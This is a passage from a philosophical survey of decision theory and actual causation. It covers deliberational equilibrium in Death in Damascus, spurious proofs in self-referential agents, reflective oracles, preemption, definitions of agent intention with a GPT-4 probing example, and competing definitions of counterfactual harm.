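Brian Skyrms (1990) described how deliberation might settle such a case. The man raises his probability of taking whichever option currently looks better, but does not become certain of it. He then revises his beliefs about the appointment book, recalculates and repeats. Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous adjustment leads to the balance point, while adjustment in separate steps may overshoot and oscillate. At the balance point the man is in deliberational equilibrium, meaning that his evaluation of the options gives him no reason to change his beliefs about what he will do. Schwarz notes that Skyrms's models guarantee an equilibrium in every decision problem, but that some other models of indecision do not.

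At equilibrium, the man knows how confident to be that he will go to Aleppo, but he still has to decide whether to go. Frank Arntzenius (2008) holds that a rational agent must always be in equilibrium. According to Soares and Levinstein, Arntzenius thinks causal decision theory ultimately tells agents only what to believe about their acts, not which acts are rational. James Joyce (2012) argues that agents must use all the free information their own deliberation provides, which leads them to equilibrium, where they may pick either option. Armendt sees no need to wait for equilibrium. He thinks causal decision theory endorses whatever looks best given the agent's beliefs when deliberation stops, and that an agent who sees where deliberation will lead in such a problem may as well just pick. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal often relies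 on a mistaken calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

The equilibrium values are also poor estimates of what the man will get. Soares and Levinstein, drawing on a counterexample by Arif Ahmed, add the option of using a truly random coin. Suppose the man can buy a fair coin whose result Death cannot foresee, and travel if it lands heads. He would survive half the time and make the journey half the time, which is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. But at equilibrium he already values each city at 0.45, so he would not pay even 0.01 for the coin, even though he survives only 1% of the time without it. The equilibrium value of 0.45 would be correct if his choice were independent of the book, which it is not.

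Some unstable problems also offer a safe option. In an example by Andy Egan, Mary can shoot her rival, which is worth 10 if she hits and −10 if she misses, or refrain, which is worth 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. While Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot, she thinks she probably has no lesion, so causal decision theory recommends shooting. Egan considers shooting irrational. Armendt replies that once Mary inclines towards shooting, she should suspect she has the lesion, and the theory then recommends refraining. In his view, Egan takes advice that suited Mary's earlier beliefs and applies it to a later decision. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (2025), defends causal decision theory by combining this kind of deliberation with an aversion to risk, which gives Mary a further reason to refrain.

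Evidential decision theory avoids the instability because it values staying at 0.01 and going at −0.09 throughout. The latest attempt to reconcile the two theories lets agents take their own inclinations into account. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) finds that this attempt fails when staying and going have different costs, unless one adds assumptions that appear forced.

*The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco 2025) explains why the man's evaluations shift. Once an agent updates on having acted, its credences in counterfactuals about its own acts become equal to its evidential probabilities. At equilibrium, the man assigns probability 0.45 to "if I went to Aleppo, I would meet Death". When he learns that he is going, this counterfactual is true exactly if Death is in Aleppo, so its probability rises to 0.99, the figure an evidential decision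 theorist uses from the start.

### When an agent can prove what it will do

The man in Damascus abandons each choice as soon as he becomes confident that he will make it. A program that can reason about its own code may have the opposite problem, in which knowing what it will choose makes it stick with a bad option.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own source code and the source code of its environment, where its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

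We would expect it to find no such proof. But in the logic that the agent uses, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0". The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half has a false antecedent and is also true.
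4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this too, by reasoning about its own code.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent can therefore prove S.
6. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and more thinking will not help, because S is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, since the agent rejects the $10 only because of a conditional that its own rejection makes true.

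Changing the order of the proof search helps in simple cases. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and takes whichever bill it first proves to be better, will take the $10. But if the surroundings pay the same amounts through a more complicated program, the shortest available proof may be spurious.

A little uncertainty about the hardware does not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent is nearly certain it will take the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to come with the other harm that damaged circuits would do. If it always goes left for this reason, it never learns what the right path is like.

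### Changing an act instead of a mathematical fact

Lewis's account at first seems to have the same fault as the agent's logic, since it counts every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent as true. If it is a mathematical fact that a program outputs 5, then on this account "if it output 10, it would get 10" and "if it output 10, it would get 0" are both true, so they don't help in choosing an output.

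But the agent can suppose that its arm picks up the $10 bill, perhaps because of one of Lewis's small miracles, without supposing that mathematics is different. In the closest world where this happens, it has $10. Interventionists get the same answer by replacing the decision's function with the constant 10. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, similarly holds that an agent should not infer the payoff of an option from having chosen it. Process theorists contribute less here, because no process connects the agent to a payoff from a bill it leaves on the table.

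Demski and Garrabrant would answer that replacing the decision's function is easy only from outside, because whoever does it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. They consider that division most of the difficulty. An incentive analyst works from outside and makes the division by drawing the diagram. But the analyst also assumes that the agent is competent, and this agent would take the $5 even though the diagram shows that $10 is better. Someone who inferred its goals from this choice might conclude that it preferred $5 to $10. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to take the $5, but they present the error as a sign that nobody fully understands how an agent inside the world should evaluate its options.

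Designers can also force an agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. These random actions are close to real interventions, and the agent learns from them what taking each bill pays. The agent may still learn the wrong thing if others can predict its ordinary behaviour. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, which may pay well, but would never hire an applicant whose normal policy was to steal.

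To evaluate a normal policy, one has to intervene on the decision rule, which also removes the instability in Damascus. A rule of always staying averages 0.01 and a rule of always going averages −0.09, so staying is better, although the man will almost certainly die. This intervention is physically possible if someone can install the rule before Death writes in his book. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) similarly argues that, in the ordinary Newcomb problem, the two theories give different advice only if the agent can think at length after the predictor has set up the boxes, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction.

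Evaluating rules by intervention also avoids mistakes that come from conditioning on an act. In a case that Soares and Levinstein discuss, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, her paying would be evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But a rule of paying does not make termites any less likely, and it loses her $1,000 whenever there are none.

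*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that agents following either causal or evidential decision theory fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. This seems too strong, since a causal decision theorist can accept that their decision rule affects the prediction and still intervene on the act.

### Oracles and impossible suppositions

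In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a way for agents to reason about one another without contradiction. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can ask it whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle stays consistent by answering yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists, although no ordinary program can compute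 its answers.

This gives deliberational equilibrium a precise model, but it changes the problem. Suppose Death predicts the man's choice by running the man's decision procedure, with a 1% error rate, and each run consults the oracle separately. The man still goes to Aleppo with probability 0.449. But Death's run and the man's own choice are now independent, so the man survives about half the time and actually averages 0.45. The equilibrium value is correct only because Death can no longer foresee the actual choice. The proposal also relies on interventions, because these agents treat an action as an input to their surroundings and work out what would follow from each input. They therefore avoid the spurious proof about the $10 bill, but they defect against a twin, as other causal decision theorists do.

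Functional decision theory requires something stronger, because it asks what would happen if the function an agent computes had a different output. This is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. Some philosophers extend Lewis's account by adding impossible worlds, so that counterpossibles can be false as well as true. The analyst then has to say which impossible worlds are closest. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask which laws of logic a program would violate by producing a different output, and how this would affect other programs. They doubt that these questions are meaningful, but think that updateless decision theory needs some answer to them.

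Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that if a short proof leads from an impossible supposition to some result, that result is what would have happened had the supposition been true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program that chooses between outputting 1 and outputting something else. Outputting 1 earns 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it is inconsistent. Any other output earns 5. The program outputs 1 only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that doing so yields 10.

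Suppose the program did output 1. Peano arithmetic would then prove that the program outputs 1 and that this yields 10, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the program would receive 0. This argument is a short proof that outputting 1 yields 0. Yet Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems clear that outputting 1 would have yielded 10.

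An engineer could check this by overwriting the program's output with 1 and reading the payoff, which would be 10. The interventionist account therefore gives the intuitive answer without supposing anything impossible. It cannot fully replace counterpossibles, because overwriting one program's output does not change what a copy or a predictor computes from the same code.

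## Preemption and the reasons for an action

An agent choosing what to do needs to know what each option would bring about. Someone investigating an action afterwards usually asks which event caused the outcome and whether the agent intended it. Knowing what depended on the action is not always enough to answer these questions, because a backup may have been ready to produce the same outcome.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw caused the breakage. But if she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the breakage does not depend on her throw. Philosophers call this late preemption, because the backup process, here Billy's throw, is still running when the outcome occurs. In early preemption, something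 stops the backup process before the outcome occurs, as when Billy throws only if Suzy does not.

### Lewis and the process theorists on the bottle

Lewis's chains of dependence handle early preemption. Once Suzy has thrown and Billy has put down his stone, the bottle would survive if her stone vanished in mid-air. The breakage therefore depends on the stone's flight, which depends on her throw. This does not work in late preemption, because Billy's stone is also in flight and would break the bottle even if Suzy's vanished.

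Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, traces Lewis's attempts to solve this problem. Lewis first argued that whether one event causes another should not depend on events outside the process connecting them. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause of the breakage if an exact copy of the events from her throw to the breakage would form a chain of dependence in a world without Billy. Lewis called this relation quasi-dependence.

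Quasi-dependence gives the wrong answer in another kind of case. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. Without the major's order, the advance would have depended on the sergeant's. Both orders are therefore causes under quasi-dependence, although only the major's seems to be one.

Lewis's later theory of influence handles both examples. Small changes to Suzy's throw would change how and when the bottle breaks, while similar changes to Billy's would make almost no difference. Changing the major's order would change what the soldiers do. But Marcellesi considers a counterexample by Tomasz Bigaj decisive. A criminal moves a railway switch an hour before a train arrives, and the train runs onto a dead-end track and crashes. If he had moved the switch a little earlier, more slowly or with his other hand, the crash would have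 been exactly the same. Moving the switch therefore does not influence the crash in Lewis's sense, even though it plainly caused the crash.

Process theorists can handle the case of the bottle more easily. Suzy's stone passes momentum to the glass and Billy's does not, so on Dowe's theory only her throw is a cause, whatever would have happened without it. The case of the soldiers is harder for them, because sound from both orders reaches the soldiers' ears.

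### Holding part of the actual situation fixed

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, keeps the comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but lets us hold parts of the actual situation fixed when we make it. On this definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
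2. For some set of other variables, if we hold them at their actual values and change X, the outcome does not occur.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If it stands for several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, the condition amounts to simple dependence. Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Pearl, also let us give other variables values they did not actually have, for example by supposing that Billy had not thrown. Those versions needed a further condition to prevent Billy's throw from also counting as a cause.

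To apply the modified definition, we need variables for each throw, for whether each stone hits the bottle, and for whether the bottle breaks. Suzy's stone hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle breaks if either stone hits.

Suzy threw and the bottle broke, so her throw meets the first condition. For the second, we hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit and suppose that Suzy did not throw. Neither stone then hits, and the bottle survives. Her throw meets the third condition because it is a single variable. Billy's throw fails the second condition. To make the bottle depend on his throw, we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's stone missed, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that we cannot do this because her stone hit.

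The supposition about Suzy is still strange, because in it Billy's accurate throw misses an intact bottle. *Causality Without Causal Models* grants that fixing variables in this way seems ad hoc at first, but defends it as a way to isolate the influence that travels along one path. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) instead checks what happens when the cause is removed together with the backups it preempted. If neither Suzy nor Billy throws, the bottle survives. But this check can only confirm an answer we already have, because we must know which throw was the backup before we apply it.

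### A backup that makes an action almost worthless

As Hall argued, choosing the best action is a matter of how outcomes depend on actions, so preemption causes no difficulty there. If Suzy only wants the bottle to break and knows Billy will hit it, she gains nothing by throwing, even though her throw would be the cause. Preemption does cause difficulty when we ask how much an agent gains through a particular variable.

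Suppose a recommender can show a political post (D = 1), which polarises the user (X = 1), or an apolitical post (D = 0), which does not. If the recommender does not polarise the user, a partner site does (B = 1). The recommender's utility is 1 if X = 1 or B = 1, minus a fee of 0.1 if B = 1. The political post therefore yields 1 and the apolitical post 0.9, so the recommender gains 0.1 by showing the political post.

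The partner might survey the user after the post and act only if the user is still moderate, in which case X triggers the backup. Or it might check which post the recommender chose, in which case D triggers the backup directly. We calculate the instrumental control effect by keeping the political post but setting X to 0, the value it would have had under the apolitical post.

| | Partner surveys the user | Partner checks the post |
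|---|---|---|
| Political post | 1 | 1 |
| Apolitical post | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Political post, with X set to 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Effect through X | 0.1 | 1 |

If the partner surveys users, it finds that this user is still moderate and steps in, so utility falls only to 0.9. If it checks posts, it finds a political post and does nothing, so utility falls to 0. The second calculation holds the backup at its actual value, just as we held Billy's miss fixed to show that Suzy broke the bottle. It measures what polarising the user contributes if no backup will step in.

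The figure of 1 is correct, but it omits the political post's other effect. When the partner checks posts, a political post keeps the partner idle, which by itself would lower utility from 0.9 to 0. The post also polarises the user, which raises utility from 0 to 1, so the net gain is 0.1.

In both cases the user's polarisation has an instrumental control incentive, so the graphical test correctly allows for one. However, the size of the effect is a poor guide to how the recommender will behave. If showing political posts carried an extra penalty of 0.2, the recommender would switch to apolitical ones, although the effect of 1 might suggest that it would accept a much larger penalty. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its graphical results do not help compare the strengths of incentives. This example shows that the nested counterfactual is not a reliable measure of strength either.

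If the partner charged no fee, a recommender that showed apolitical posts would already get 1 through the partner. Changing X would add nothing, so either post would be optimal and the incentive would disappear, because the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy.

Records of past posts cannot show how the partner decides, because X always equals D. An experimenter could prevent a political post from polarising a user and see whether the partner steps in. An engineer could also check whether the partner receives data about users' opinions or only about posts.

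### What an agent intends

Incentive researchers have also used these models to define what an agent is trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises a definition of intention that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. Under both definitions, whether an agent intends an effect depends on whether some other action would be at least as good if the effect were guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not want the fire if the money were coming anyway. But he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

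An agent may also have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The definitions therefore look for a set of variables Y such that

E[U under policy π] ≤ E[U under policy π′, with Y as it would be under π],

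where π is the agent's policy and π′ is an alternative. The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller set meets the condition. This excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter that Alice will now receive.

For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends to influence every variable in such a set. It intends to bring about a particular value if that value is also possible under its policy and no other possible value would be better for it. Ward and colleagues object that this can attribute the wrong intention. Suppose a recommender earns utility from viewing time, and earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep, yet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition implies that it intends only the viewing time recorded while users sleep, and not the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause. Their critics' definition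 avoids this by guaranteeing particular outcomes in particular settings of the exogenous terms.

Intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. The two concepts can still disagree once the graph is given specific probabilities and utilities. In the original recommender example, political posts would still be the better choice if 60% of users were going to be polarised anyway. By the 2018 definition, the recommender therefore does not intend to influence opinions, although it prefers political posts only because they change opinions. Ward and colleagues' definition could give either answer, depending on how each user would respond to each kind of post, which experiments cannot fully reveal.

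### Intending what would have happened anyway

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The restriction to the agent's own model matters in one of their examples, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

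The proof is meant to show the stronger result that, with no other variable held fixed, the intended outcome would not have occurred under the alternative policy. Ward and colleagues also state as a corollary that an agent cannot intend an outcome that would occur whatever the agent did.

The backup example contradicts the corollary. Suppose we add a variable for whether the user ends up polarised, and let utility be 1 if so, minus any fee paid to the partner. The user ends up polarised whichever post the recommender shows. To make the apolitical post as good as the political one, we have to guarantee both that the user is polarised and that the partner stays idle. If we guarantee only that the user is polarised, the recommender still pays the fee and gets 0.9. If we guarantee only that the partner stays idle, the user remains moderate and the recommender gets 0. The two outcomes therefore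 form a minimal set, and the recommender intends both, even though the user would have been polarised anyway.

The theorem still holds in this example, because Halpern's definition lets us hold the partner idle. With the partner idle, the user's polarisation depends on the post, so the recommender's decision is an actual cause of it. We can repair the general proof in the same way, by holding fixed the other outcomes that the agent intends in the same case. Preemption therefore matters to an agent's reasons, even though it does not affect which action is best.

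The definition is less convincing when the agent loses nothing by relying on the backup. The political and apolitical posts are then equally good without any guarantee, so the minimal set is empty and, under the definition, the recommender intends nothing by showing a political post. The definition also implies that an assassin who cares only that the victim dies, and who knows that a colleague would otherwise shoot, intends nothing by shooting. A court would hardly accept that the assassin did not intend the death, even though the assassin arguably had no reason to prefer shooting to leaving it to the colleague.

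Ward and colleagues also propose a test that does not require knowing the agent's utility or beliefs. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user told the language model GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

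In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead have inferred from the added sentence what the instructions were for, or given more weight to avoiding harm because of it. In Woodward's terms, the sentence violates condition M2, because it can affect the response in ways that don't depend on the user's supposed knowledge.

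### When a backup would have done the same harm

Researchers have also tried to define harm, so that designers can train systems to avoid it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare a person's utility with what it would have been had the agent taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. They define harm as the expected shortfall, counting only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

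They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but only the second treatment kills people who would have recovered without it. If whether it kills a patient is independent of whether that patient would have recovered untreated, it harms 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients. An agent that maximises utility minus λ times harm, for any positive λ, prefers the first treatment.

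*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects that this definition does not use a sophisticated account of actual causation. In one of its examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with not bombing shows no harm, yet the drone surely harmed them. On the paper's account, an event harms someone if, roughly, it is an actual cause of that person's utility being lower than a default level. The account uses a version of Halpern's definition of actual causation that contrasts the actual event with a specified alternative.

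The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Richens and colleagues also noticed that the standard puzzles about harm are the same as those about actual causation, and for such cases they offer a measure restricted to particular causal paths. A defender of their definition could reply that the rival account is too permissive, because an action might be an actual cause of a bad outcome without doing harm.

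The backup example gives some support to this reply. Suppose the partner checks posts, and the recommender shows an apolitical one. This post does not polarise the user, so the partner steps in and does so. If the recommender had shown a political post instead, and we hold fixed that its own post does not polarise the user, the partner would have stayed idle and the user would have remained moderate. By Halpern's definition, showing the apolitical post was therefore an actual cause of the user's polarisation, and so would showing the political post have been. A designer who penalised the recommender whenever its choice was an actual cause of polarisation would penalise both choices equally, so the recommender would go on showing political posts.

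Both accounts also need someone to choose a default. If a system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies, the family may compare the outcome with what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital may answer that using the system was the best policy overall, and that only outcomes possible under this policy matter. Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, because it shows what the two sides disagree about. Designers still have to settle the disagreement before they can train a system to avoid harm.

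*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) makes a different criticism of the counterfactual approach, which is that even a perfect experiment can only place bounds on the harm. In the example of the two treatments, an experiment would show only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. For each treatment, the share of all patients whom it kills but who would have recovered without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, so the experiment could not show which treatment is more harmful.

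The paper also shows that rankings by counterfactual harm can go in a circle when there are more than two possible outcomes. For example, suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and treatments A, B and C give them these results, where higher is better:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second type | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third type | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching from A to B makes two thirds of patients worse off, and so does switching from B to C or from C to A. If we rank treatments by how many people a switch would harm, there is no best one. The paper recommends an interventionist measure that uses only average results under each treatment, which experiments can establish. That measure avoids both problems, but it cannot distinguish failing to save a patient from killing one who would have lived.

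### Choosing variables and deciding what is normal

Whether a definition of actual causation counts an event as a cause can depend on which variables we use to describe the situation. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. If we only have variables for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match together are a cause under Halpern's definition, but neither is a cause alone. If we add a variable for whether the match starts the fire in the absence of lightning, the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause.

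Halpern considers this an advantage because someone who adds the variable evidently cares whether the lightning was responsible, and the model can be used to answer that question. This is reasonable when an investigator chooses the variables to suit the inquiry, but less reassuring in a dispute about blame, where the arsonist's lawyer would have a reason to prefer the second model.

Another example shows why researchers have appealed to what is normal. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. Under Halpern's definition, it is not a cause if a single variable represents which track the train took. But if each track has its own variable, we can hold fixed that the train did not take the left track and suppose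 that the engineer left the switch alone. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone cannot determine actual causes, and added a theory of what is normal. In the train case, this lets us reject the supposition, because it is abnormal for a train to avoid the track the switch directs it to. But it also seems abnormal for Billy's accurate throw to miss an intact bottle, and Suzy's throw counted as a cause only because we supposed this. Anyone who appeals to normality must explain why it excludes one supposition and allows the other. The recommender whose partner checks posts has the same causal structure as the train with two track variables, so this explanation also affects whether its political post counts as a cause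 of the user's polarisation.

In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) finds a similar problem in recent definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee does not. Later, a trainee surgeon saves the same victim while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The two cases have the same structure, and each trainee seems to have caused the outcome. But the definitions allow us to set aside a supervisor's intention only if it is abnormal, for instance because it violates a moral norm. Only the supervising assassin's intention violates such a norm, so the definitions imply that the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon did not cause the survival.

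Beckers also proves that a definition Andreas and Günther present as an alternative to counterfactual accounts is equivalent to a counterfactual definition. He doubts that intuitions about examples can decide between definitions, since Andreas and Günther have changed their minds about what distinguishes the main cases. Halpern likewise knew of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and hoped only to show that his was useful.

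Researchers continue to use it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) both identify causes by holding variables at their actual values. The second paper also notes that in 2025 Beckers extended work on actual causation to models in which chance remains even after we specify every cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), however, notes that no one has yet found a universal mathematical definition of actual causation, and that some philosophers now argue for several concepts of it instead of one.

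An investigator can follow the pluralists by stating what each counterfactual holds fixed. The user would have ended up polarised even without the recommender's political post, but would have remained moderate if the partner had also stayed idle. Both statements are true, and an engineer who controls both systems can test them. Calling the post "the cause" would add no information about what either system did, although a court might still need to decide whether the recommender's owner should be held responsible for it.
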